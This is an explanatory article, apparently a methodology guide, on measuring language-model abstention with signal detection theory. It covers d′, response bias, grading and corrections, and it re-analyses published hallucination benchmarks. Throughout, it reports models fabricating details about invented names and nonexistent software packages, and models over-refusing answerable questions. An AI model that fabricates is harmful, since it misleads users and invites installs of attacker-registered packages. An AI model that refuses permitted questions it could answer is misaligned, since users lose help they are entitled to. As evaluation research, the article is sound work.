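| Real names | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 |

The tester can place the cut-off after any of the first three labels and count everything to its left as an abstention:

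| Labels counted as abstentions | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| NA | 50% | 5% |
| NA and limited | 80% | 20% |
| NA, limited and intermediate | 95% | 50% |

Each row shows the hit rate and false-alarm rate that a yes-or-no test would produce if the model's threshold were at that point. A single run therefore gives three points on the model's ROC curve, which shows the pairs of rates that one level of sensitivity allows as the threshold moves. The labels must be in the right order, but they need not be evenly spaced.

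Münch and colleagues asked models to rate their knowledge of thousands of real species, but compared those ratings with the number of Google results for each species, not with the ratings for invented names.

A grader can build a similar scale from free text by giving each reply a level, from denying that the thing exists, through "I don't know" and a hedged guess, to stating facts without a caveat. "It began in 1742, I think" then counts as a hedged guess, and the grader doesn't have to force it into one of two categories.

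### Wrong answers about real names

The two-way count treats every answer about a real name as a correct rejection, even a false one. Suppose two models each abstain on 10 of 100 real names. One answers 85 correctly and 5 wrongly, while the other answers 40 correctly and 50 wrongly. Both have a false-alarm rate of 10%. To tell them apart, the tester needs a third outcome for real names. The grader in *Over-Searching* uses three labels (correct, incorrect and not attempted), and Kirichenko and colleagues grade correctness in a separate step.

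The false-alarm rate also combines abstentions on questions the model would have answered correctly with abstentions on questions it would have got wrong. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, separate these cases with a forced guess. When the model says "I don't know", the researchers ask for its best guess and compare it with the reference answer. A wrong guess suggests that the abstention prevented an error, and a correct one suggests that it was unnecessary.

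Zong and colleagues ask only questions with verifiable answers, so the signal to detect is a wrong answer instead of an invented name. When the model abstains, its forced guess counts as the answer it withheld. The hit rate is the proportion of wrong answers that the model withheld, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of correct answers that it withheld. Zong and colleagues report the hit rate as "error capture" and 1 minus the false-alarm rate as "correct answer retention". The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is Youden's J, which is 1 if the model withholds all its wrong answers and no correct ones, and 0 if it withholds the same proportion of each.

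I-CALM compares several prompts on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known facts. One asks the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain. The full I-CALM prompt asks for a confidence score and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. It also announces payoffs, which exist only in the prompt's wording, of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining.

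| Model and prompt | Questions answered | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" | 29.0% | 87.7% | 53.2% | 0.345 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 63.6% | 19.2% | 0.444 |
| Llama 3 8B, "I don't know" | 0.2% | 100% | 99.4% | 0.006 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 68.5% | 19.5% | 0.490 |

With the simpler prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the answers it would have gotten right. The I-CALM prompt made abstention more selective in both models. But for GPT-5 mini, a plain cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better, with a J of 0.482.

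In a test with invented names, the forced guess is useful only for the real ones, because every guess about an invented name is wrong. For real names, the guess is a practical way to estimate what a model knows, which scoring by knowledge requires. If a model abstains on 20 of 100 real names and then guesses 6 of them correctly, the false-alarm rate is still 20%, but only 6 of the abstentions withheld a correct answer. Some correct guesses will be luck, especially when a question has few possible answers. The tester should ask for the guess only after recording the first reply, because announcing it in advance, as one of Zong and colleagues' prompts does, might make a model more likely to abstain.

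### Offering an "Unknown" option

Prompt wording alone can cause a model to abstain. With no instruction about uncertainty, Llama 3 8B answered 96.3% of the PopQA questions. When instructed to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered almost none.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, using logic questions whose correct answer was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. They then removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, and the models answered about 66% of them correctly.

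The models answered 66% of these questions correctly, but random guessing between true and false would give 50%. If they either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew the answer to about 32% of the questions, so Ling and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the models could answer most of them. The option therefore kept the models from giving some answers they knew, but many of the other abstentions may reflect real uncertainty. The models also abstained more on problems that needed more steps, and much more on problems where "Unknown" was the correct answer.

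Replacing the option "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. Ling and colleagues infer from this that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention. But one model explicitly chose "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty", so models may instead use whichever spare option is available when they are unsure. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions had little effect, and the effect on true-or-false questions was weaker in larger models.

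The effect may not be the same size for questions about names as for logic problems. But the PopQA results show that inviting a model to abstain can also have a large effect on factual questions. A tester who wants to know how a model treats ordinary questions should not mention abstention in the prompt. A second run on both lists can include the invitation to measure how much it changes the two rates.

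### A scoring rule

A tester could adopt the following procedure:

1. Set aside unfinished replies and report their number for each list.
2. Label a reply as an answer if it states anything about the named thing as if the thing were real, even with a caveat or without the detail requested.
3. Label every other reply as an abstention. This includes "I don't know", a denial that the thing exists, a visible spelling correction, a request for context, and a guess from the parts of the name that the model presents as a guess.
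4. For real names, also mark each answer as correct, wrong or lacking the requested detail. After each abstention, ask for a best guess and score it separately.
5. Have two people label at least 100 random replies from each list, without seeing the grader's labels, and report the grader's errors in each direction.
6. Check a sample of the abstentions on invented names for false claims about other things, and report the proportion that contain any.

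## Calculating sensitivity and response bias

Once the grader has labelled every reply, the tester can calculate the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F). Signal detection formulas convert these rates into sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), and response bias, written c. Some test designs produce values that look precise but mean little.

### The z transform

Both formulas use the z transform. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve with that share of the curve's area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) is 0.

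| Proportion | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | −2.33 | −1.64 | −1.28 | −0.52 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.33 |

The z values are symmetrical around 50%, so z(1 − p) = −z(p). The same change in percentage changes z more near 0% and 100%, where the bell curve's tails are thin. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25 to z, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.10. Wixted lists the functions for the conversion: NORM.S.INV in Excel, qnorm in R and norminv in MATLAB.

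### Deriving the two formulas

This calculation assumes that the evidence values for real names and for invented names follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, which is the unit of measurement. Zero is halfway between the two means, which are d′ apart, so the mean is d′/2 for invented names and −d′/2 for real names. The language model abstains whenever the evidence exceeds the threshold c. The model of recognition memory in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) has the same form, with studied items in place of invented names and new items in place of real names.

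The hit rate is the share of the invented names' curve to the right of c, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the real names' curve to the right of c:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position back into a proportion. Applying z to both sides removes it:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the sensitivity, and adding the two lines gives −2c:

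**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]**

A d′ of 0 means the model abstains equally often on both kinds of name, and a negative d′ means it abstains more often on real names.

Two rates determine two unknowns exactly, so the formulas fit any pair of rates and can't be used to test their own assumptions. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that testing them requires graded replies, and that equal spread is the more doubtful assumption. If the spreads differ, d′ changes when the threshold moves, even though the overlap between the curves stays the same.

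### Two models with equal sensitivity

Take two new models, A and B, and ask each about 200 invented and 200 real names.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on invented names | 180 of 200 (90%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Abstains on real names | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| z(H) | 1.282 | 0.524 |
| z(F) | −0.524 | −1.282 |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| c | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Fabrication rate | 10% | 30% |

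Model B fabricates three times as often as model A, but the two have the same sensitivity. Model A is biased towards abstaining because its threshold is 0.38 standard deviations to the left of the midpoint, while model B's is the same distance to the right, which biases it towards answering. Moving A's threshold 0.76 standard deviations to the right would give it the same rates as B.

A model with A's fabrication rate of 10% and B's false-alarm rate of 10% would need a d′ of 2.56. Neither A nor B could achieve both rates by changing only its threshold.

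Some researchers measure response bias with β instead of c. β is the height of the signal curve at the threshold divided by the height of the noise curve there, which is about 0.50 for A and 1.98 for B. The natural logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d′, so a change in sensitivity can change β while c stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov give this as one reason for the growing preference for c.

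### Papers that use other labels

A researcher could equally treat real names as the signal and answering as the positive response. The hit rate would then be 1 − F, the proportion of real names that the model answers, and the false-alarm rate would be 1 − H, the proportion of invented names that it answers. Because z(1 − p) = −z(p), sensitivity would be z(H) − z(F), the same d′ as before, and response bias would be ½[z(H) + z(F)], which is c with the opposite sign.

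The sign of c depends on which response counts as a hit, even when the behaviour is the same. For example, the average rates in the over-claiming study by Paulhus and colleagues give a d′ of 0.52 and a c of +0.41, a reluctance to claim, if a hit is claiming a real item. If a hit is instead not claiming an invented item, the same rates give the same d′ but a c of −0.41, a readiness to withhold a claim.

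Two 2026 papers on when models should act use the same formulas with opposite labels. In *AgentAbstain*, a hit is abstaining on a task the model should not attempt, so a positive c means the model leans towards acting. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a hit is acting when the model should act, so a positive c means it is reluctant to act. The second paper follows the usual practice in psychology of calling a positive c "conservative". If abstaining on an invented name counts as a hit, a "conservative" model is one that readily answers, the opposite of what most readers would expect. Some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula for c. It is safer to state in words which way the model leans.

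Swapping only one of the two labels makes d′ negative. If the invented name is still the signal but answering counts as the positive response, model A has a d′ of −1.81. When every model in a table has a negative d′, a swapped label is a likely cause.

### Sampling error

A different set of 200 names would have given slightly different rates. The usual approximation for the standard error of d′ is:

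SE(d′) = √[ H(1 − H) / (n₁ · φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂ · φ(z(F))²) ]

Here n₁ is the number of invented names, n₂ is the number of real names, and φ is the height of the normal curve. Dividing by the squared height accounts for how the z transform stretches differences near 0 and 1. For model A, the invented names contribute 0.0146 and the real names 0.0087. The standard error of d′ is the square root of their sum, 0.15, so its 95% interval runs from about 1.51 to 2.11. The standard error of c is always half that of d′, so the 95% interval for A's c runs from about −0.53 to −0.23.

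With 50 names of each kind, the standard error of A's d′ would double to 0.31. Invented names are easy to produce in bulk, but using 350 of them with only 50 real names would give a standard error of 0.21, higher than with 200 of each, because most of the error would come from the short list.

*AgentAbstain* uses a stratified bootstrap to get its intervals. The method resamples each list with replacement thousands of times, recalculating d′ each time. This avoids the normal approximation, which is poor for short lists, where d′ can take only a limited number of values.

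The formula treats every name as an independent piece of evidence. Rewording the questions about the same names makes the estimate more precise for those names but does little to show how the model would treat others. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used signal detection theory to study refusals, with unsafe requests as the signal. They tested ten open models on 850 requests under many system prompts, but three commercial ones on only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost. With 15 unsafe and 15 safe requests, the standard error for a model with A's rates would be about 0.56. Gupta and Tanwisuth warn against comparing absolute values of d′ across these unequal samples.

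### Rates of 0% and 100%

If a model abstains on every invented name, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. A false-alarm rate of 0 gives a z value of negative infinity. Finite samples can produce these rates even when the true rates are less extreme, so researchers adjust the counts before applying z.

The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the number of abstentions and 1 to the number of names on each list. A model that abstains on 200 of 200 invented names then has a hit rate of 200.5/201, or 0.9975. The main alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing 1 with 1 − 1/(2n) and 0 with 1/(2n), where n is the number of names on the list. Wixted explains this rule with the example of a person who gets 25 of 25 items right. The person's true rate is probably above 24/25, or 96%, so the rule uses 98%, halfway between 96% and 100%.

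Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two methods in simulations. Citing his results, Stanislaw and Todorov say that the log-linear method works reasonably well and that the other may be less satisfactory. They add that advocates of the log-linear method apply it whether or not any rate is extreme. This treats all models alike and changes d′ little in ordinary cases. Model A's d′, for example, falls only from 1.81 to 1.79.

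When a rate really is extreme, the number of names largely determines the result. Suppose a model abstains on all the invented names and on 10% of the real ones:

| Names of each kind | Corrected hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.990 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 0.9975 | 4.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.99975 | 4.8 |

The behaviour is the same in every row. A longer list with no fabrications is stronger evidence of high sensitivity, but the value of d′ still comes mostly from the correction. It is more accurate to report a lower limit for d′, since the test sets no upper limit. With 200 hits out of 200, the true hit rate is very probably above 98.5%, which puts d′ above about 3.5 if the false-alarm rate is 10%.

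Short lists make this worse. *New improved gamma*, a paper on measuring people's judgements of their own memory, gives an example in which the 1/(2n) rule changes a rate based on ten answers from 1 to 0.95. With five answers, the rule changes it to 0.90. A tester who calculates d′ separately for small categories, such as elections or legal terms, would see differences that come only from the number of names in each.

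The correction can also distort d′ when the lists differ in length. A model that abstains on all of 200 invented and 50 real names has corrected rates of 0.9975 and 0.990, which give a d′ of 0.47 even though the model has shown no ability to tell the names apart. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, most researchers set d′ to 0 when both uncorrected rates are 0 or both are 1.

Very low rates can also dominate the result without reaching 0. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tests whether models can match names across writing systems. One model gave 14 false alarms in 3,606 trials when both names were in Latin script, and 1 when both were in one other script. After the log-linear correction, the 13 additional false alarms change z(F) by 0.69. Model A would have to reduce its false-alarm rate from 30% to 11% to change its z(F) by that much.

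Regression can also estimate d′ and c. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* reports a study in which doctors decided whether to refer patients urgently, with 24 cases of each kind. Some doctors had no hits or no false alarms. The researchers calculated corrected values for each doctor and also fitted one regression to all the decisions. The regression needed no correction because the doctors with errors contributed to the overall estimate. Regression would not help a tester with one model that never fabricated, since the best-fitting d′ would still be infinite.

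### A test with a ceiling

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) studied whether a model can tell its own words from a user's. In each trial, the model either received a pair of words or received one word and supplied the second. It then had to identify the source of the second word. The signal was a word the model had supplied, and a positive response was one that attributed the word to the model.

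In the first experiment, all six models recognised all of their own words. Each word was still in the conversation when they were asked about it, so they only had to look it up. The log-linear correction lowered every model's hit rate from 1 to about 0.997. This made z(H) about 2.75 for all of them, so only the false-alarm rate could vary between models.

With z(H) fixed at 2.75, c always equals d′/2 − 2.75, so the two measures carry the same information. Gemma 3 12B wrongly claimed 52% of the user's words in the multi-turn version of the task, which gives a d′ of about 2.7 and a c of about −1.4. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly claimed under 6% in the single-turn version, which gives a d′ of about 4.3 and a c of about −0.6. Llama may have been better at telling the sources apart, or it may have been less inclined to claim a word and lost too few hits for the test to detect. Ranjan and colleagues conclude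 that neither measure can separate sensitivity from bias here.

Wixted advises changing the procedure in such cases, because frequent extreme rates usually mean that a task is too easy, has too few trials or induces a strong bias. Ranjan and colleagues made the task harder in their second experiment by asking about the words only after the model had worked through a whole list. The ceiling effect disappeared, and without feedback most models had a d′ near 0, while Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.0 with the shorter list.

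A test with invented names reaches the same ceiling if the names are too obviously fake. In that case, more plausible names would separate the models better than any correction.

### Errors by the grader

A grader that makes mistakes changes both rates before the tester calculates anything. Suppose it wrongly labels 5% of abstentions as answers and 5% of answers as abstentions. Model A's measured rates become:

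H = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

F = 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.32

A grader that mislabels 5% of the responses in each category can lower a model's measured d′ from 1.81 to 1.55. The loss is larger for better models. A model with a true hit rate of 99% and a true false-alarm rate of 1% has a d′ of 4.65, but this grader would reduce it to 3.13. Even a perfect model could not score above 3.29.

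*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) analyses how such errors change a measured rate. If the grader detects a proportion TPR of true abstentions and wrongly counts a proportion FPR of answers as abstentions, a true rate x becomes TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x). Any difference between two rates therefore shrinks by the factor TPR − FPR, here 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the gap between Model A's two rates falls from 60 percentage points to 54. d′ also shrinks, but not by a fixed factor, because the z transform is nonlinear.

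Grading errors in only one direction can make equally sensitive models appear to differ in sensitivity. For example, a grader might recognise every abstention but also count 10% of answers as abstentions, perhaps because they contain caveats.

| | True d′ | Measured d′ | True c | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.81 | 1.67 | −0.38 | −0.50 |
| Model B | 1.81 | 1.49 | +0.38 | +0.13 |

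B now looks less sensitive than A. Its measured sensitivity falls more because it answers most questions about real names, and the grader wrongly counts a tenth of those answers as false alarms.

A tester who knows the grader's TPR and FPR can correct the measured rate by subtracting FPR and dividing the result by TPR − FPR. For A's hit rate with the first grader, (0.86 − 0.05)/0.90 recovers the original 0.90. The grader's rates are themselves estimated from a hand-labelled sample, so they have sampling error, and they may differ between models or between the two lists.

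An overall agreement figure is not enough to calculate these two rates. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, the automated labels matched one person's on 72 of 105 replies (68.6%) when sorting into six categories. Their signal detection analysis only needs to separate refusals from all other replies, and most of the disagreements involved a category called safe help.

### Mixing common and rare names

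Suppose a model abstains on 90% of invented names, on 5% of common real names and on 60% of rare real names.

| Real names in the test | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common only | 5% | 2.93 | +0.18 |
| 80% common, 20% rare | 16% | 2.28 | −0.14 |
| Half and half | 32.5% | 1.74 | −0.41 |
| Rare only | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |

The tester can get almost any sensitivity between 1.03 and 2.93 for this model by changing the mixture of the two kinds of name. An even mixture gives 1.74, which is lower than 1.98, the average of the values for each kind alone, and doesn't describe how well the model handles either kind.

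The model's threshold is in the same place in every row, 1.28 standard deviations below the peak for invented names. The value of c changes, so that the model appears to lean slightly towards answering in the first row and strongly towards abstaining in the last, because rare names have a peak further to the right than common ones. This moves the midpoint from which c is measured. Like the false-alarm rate, d′ and c therefore need separate figures for common and rare names.

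Pooling several models causes a similar distortion. Combining the replies of A and B gives a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, so the pooled d′ is 1.68, although each model has a d′ of 1.81 on its own. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only when both sensitivity and response bias are comparable. Averaging the separate d′ values, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did across system prompts, avoids this reduction.

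### Other measures

Several simpler measures also combine the two rates.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | H − F | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | (H + 1 − F)/2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Corrected for guessing | (H − F)/(1 − F) | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Diagnosticity ratio | H/F | 3 | 7 |
| Area under the ROC curve, assuming equal spread | Φ(d′/√2) | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On the same replies, A scores higher on the correction for guessing, but B scores higher on the diagnosticity ratio. Each measure, like percentage correct, depends on its own assumptions about how evidence leads to decisions.

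Youden's J and balanced accuracy contain the same information, since balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. They fit a theory of sensitivity in which the model either recognises for certain that a name is real or invented, or guesses. Suppose it recognises 60% of the invented names and 60% of the real ones, and guesses about the rest. If it abstains on three-quarters of the guesses, its hit rate is 60% + 30% = 90% and its false-alarm rate is 30%, the same as model A's. If it abstains on one-quarter of them, its rates are the same as model B's, so the two models' rates can't be used to tell which theory is right.

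The two theories predict different hit rates when a model rarely abstains. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the guessing theory with a J of 0.60 predicts a hit rate of about 61%, while the theory of two normal curves with a d′ of 1.81 predicts only 30%. If the second theory is correct, J falls from 0.60 to 0.29 when the model becomes this reluctant to abstain. A tester relying on J would then mistake a change of threshold for a loss of ability.

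Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a grader. One of their examples compares two graders on 200 violations and 800 acceptable replies. The first finds 50 violations and raises 20 false alarms, while the second finds 40 and raises none. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for the first grader, 0.61 to 0.60. With the log-linear correction, d′ is much higher for the second, about 2.4 to 1.3, though much of that gap depends on how the correction treats its lack of false alarms. For a grader that gives fixed yes-or-no labels, balanced accuracy is the better guide, because J is the factor by which the grader shrinks real differences between models. Balanced accuracy is a weaker guide to how well a language model could separate invented from real names at some other threshold.

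The area under the ROC curve measures sensitivity across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen invented name produces more evidence of being invented than a randomly chosen real one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. With graded replies, the tester can calculate it without assuming normal curves. The hypothetical ratings of invented and real bacteria gave three points on the curve, and joining them with straight lines gives an area of 0.86. This is a slight underestimate, because the true curve bulges above the lines. The d′ values at the three points are all between 1.64 and 1.68, which corresponds to an area of about 0.88.

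Yes-or-no labels give only one point to join to the corners, so the area under the lines equals the balanced accuracy. Software that receives such labels will therefore report model A's area under the curve as 0.80. The 0.90 in the table is higher because it assumes normal distributions of equal spread. Gupta and Tanwisuth make the same assumption when calculating their areas, and they note that they did not get their curves by varying the threshold.

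A tester who can read a model's internal scores can avoid that assumption. *Same Entity, Different Script* ranked the trials by the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" and calculated the area under the ROC curve from the ranking. This measure needed no correction for rare false alarms. It separated the two script conditions in every prompt language, including English, where d′ had depended mainly on the correction.

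Another way to remove the threshold is to show the model an invented name and a real one together and ask which is invented. If the model has no preference for the first or second position, its percentage correct should equal the area under the curve, so models A and B would both be right about 90% of the time. This measures only sensitivity, not how readily the model abstains, because it has to pick one of the two names.

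## Comparing models in published tests

A ranking of models by fabrication rate can look very different when readers also see the models' false-alarm rates. Few published tests report both rates, and even fewer measure them on comparable questions.

### Low fabrication rates and frequent refusals

Jung and Gonen ran the whole of PhantomBench on six small open models from 2024 and 2025. The fabrication rates depended on both the model and the question:

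| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |

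Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest average fabrication rate only because it rarely gives a date or place for an invented thing. On questions about whether something exists, it ranks fourth, and its rate is about twice that of either Qwen model.

The three models with the lowest fabrication rates also tend to abstain more on common real names, but Jung and Gonen show the abstention rates for these names only as points on a plot, which is too imprecise for calculating d′. Suppose Mistral 7B abstains on 2% of common names. If Llama 3.1 8B abstains on just over 15%, the two models are equally sensitive, and Llama's much lower fabrication rate comes entirely from its threshold. If Gemma 3 12B also abstains on 2%, Llama would have to abstain on about half of all common names for its sensitivity to be as low as Gemma's. A difference in threshold could easily explain the gap in fabrication rates between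 Llama and Mistral, but it would have to be extreme to explain the gap between Llama and Gemma.

In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues report refusal rates for real subjects. They tested 13 models, nearly all released in 2024, on invented names and on 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". In the table below, the fabrication rate is the average for the two sets of invented names. The other columns divide replies to the Wikipedia questions into refusals, correct answers and wrong answers, with unverifiable answers counted as wrong.

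| Model | Fabrication rate | Refused | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 52.0% | 30.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 18.4% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% | 56.7% | 19.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8% | 63.6% | 17.7% | 18.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.1% | 22.9% | 18.5% | 58.6% |
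| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8% | 20.0% | 39.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 19.2% | 25.6% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% | 73.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 83.5% | 1.1% | 24.2% | 74.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 74.9% |

The three models that fabricate least all refuse more than half of the questions about real subjects. GPT-4o has only the tenth-lowest fabrication rate, but it refuses very little and gives the most correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B refuses far less and fabricates far more than Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model of the same size. A threshold further towards answering would produce this pattern. Llama 3.3 answers about 10 percentage points more of the Wikipedia questions correctly, and 22 points more of them wrongly.

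The first two columns can also mislead if read alone. They favor Qwen 2.5 14B over Claude 3 Sonnet, because Qwen has a lower fabrication rate and refuses much less often. But the two models answer almost the same proportion of the Wikipedia questions correctly, and Qwen gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Claude probably refused many questions that it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

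### Why the HalluLens rates do not give a usable d′

It is tempting to take the refusal rate on Wikipedia questions as the false-alarm rate and calculate d′. For Llama 3.1 8B this gives 0.16, which would mean that the model can barely tell invented things from real ones. However, HalluLens also includes 250 Wikipedia prompts that call for a longer answer, and using those as the real items changes the result completely:

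| Model | Refused, short questions | d′ | Refused, longer prompts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 0.16 | 22.7% | 1.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6% | −0.09 | 8.7% | 1.62 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 1.93 | 0.1% | 3.21 |

The two calculations use the same hit rates but different sets of real items, and neither set is a fair match for the invented names. A short Wikipedia question asks for one detail, such as who played flute on an album, which a model may not know even if it knows the album exists. Questions about the invented names instead ask for a general description. The longer prompts are closer to that format, but Bang and colleagues left the most obscure pages out of them.

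Subject matter and grading differ too. The real questions cover topics from across Wikipedia, while the invented names cover only a few subjects. For the real questions, the grader looked for refusals due to lack of knowledge or uncertainty and did not count replies that corrected the question. For the invented names, it judged whether the model seemed to believe the named thing existed.

### Nonexistent software packages with matched controls

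*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tests models on programming requests and matches its real and invented items more closely. It includes 270 requests that no program can satisfy. Some ask for an algorithm that would break a mathematical law. Others ask the model to use a package (ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry) that nobody has published, such as "serde_ultra" for the language Rust. A model that complies also creates a security risk, because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for developers to install it.

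The researchers also wrote 91 solvable requests as controls, each a small edit of an impossible one. A control might replace the nonexistent package with a real one that does the same job. They put all the requests to 17 open models released between 2023 and 2026, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Fabrication rates for nonexistent packages and similar components varied widely by programming language:

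| Nonexistent item | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript package (npm registry) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust package (crates.io registry) | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Python package | 63% | 50% |
| Java library or interface | 33% | 15% |

The models refused the controls 1 out of 1,547 times, a false-alarm rate of 0.06%. This rate covers every kind of control, including solvable versions of the impossible algorithms, so it is not specific to packages. Some models' refusals of impossible requests therefore can't be explained by a general tendency to refuse.

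The near absence of false alarms also makes sensitivity hard to measure. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, invented details for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages and refused none of the controls. Both refusal rates were therefore zero, which may mean that the model cannot distinguish real packages from invented ones, or that its threshold favours answering so strongly that its refusals don't reveal this ability. Controls that name obscure real packages might produce enough false alarms to separate these possibilities.

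Some replies suggest that the models have relevant evidence that falls short of the threshold. In 19% of fabrications across the test, the model warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. This happened in 4% of fabrications by the two oldest models and 29% of those by the three models that fabricated least. These percentages are rough, because the grader agreed with the human labels on the type of fabrication in only 67% of the replies compared.

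MiniMax-M3, a model with 428 billion parameters, had the lowest overall fabrication rate, 23%, and was the only large model to do much better on JavaScript and Rust packages, at 50%. But on 8 of the 91 controls, it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and gave no answer. Dasu and colleagues do not count these as refusals, so the model's false-alarm rate is zero. A user would still have received no code for about 9% of the solvable requests.

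The choice of request explained more of the variance in outcomes (34%) than the choice of model (15%). On 33 of the 270 impossible requests, at least 16 of the 17 models failed. Two models could therefore get very different scores just because they were tested on different lists of nonexistent packages.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Jung and Gonen compared models of different sizes on about 1,000 invented terms and 1,200 invented entities. Averaged over the four kinds of question, the fabrication rates were:

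| Model | Terms | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.2% | 19.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 9.6% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.3% | 21.0% |

In the Qwen family, fabrication falls with size up to 14 billion parameters and then rises sharply. In both families, the largest model fabricates more than a much smaller one. Jung and Gonen correctly conclude that greater capacity does not guarantee less fabrication. But a larger model may also answer more questions about real things, which fabrication rates alone do not measure.

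The HalluLens results suggest that this happened with Llama. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had a higher fabrication rate than the 8-billion model (24.0% versus 13.2%) and a lower refusal rate on short Wikipedia questions (52.0% versus 83.1%). A simple shift of threshold does not explain the results for the 405-billion model, which fabricated less and refused less than the 8-billion model.

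In the programming test, fabrication fell more with model size on theoretically impossible tasks than on requests involving nonexistent packages, features and similar items. The fabrication rate on impossible tasks fell from 84% for models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those of 80 billion or more. On nonexistent items it fell from 88% to 61%, and the correlation with size was not statistically significant. Two OpenAI models that share a training recipe, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, fabricated on 79% and 80% of the requests involving nonexistent items. Dasu and colleagues infer that larger models get better at recognising well-known impossibilities but not at noticing that something with a plausible name doesn't exist. A model can reject an impossible algorithm by applying a theorem, but it can't tell from the name "serde_ultra" that the package doesn't exist.

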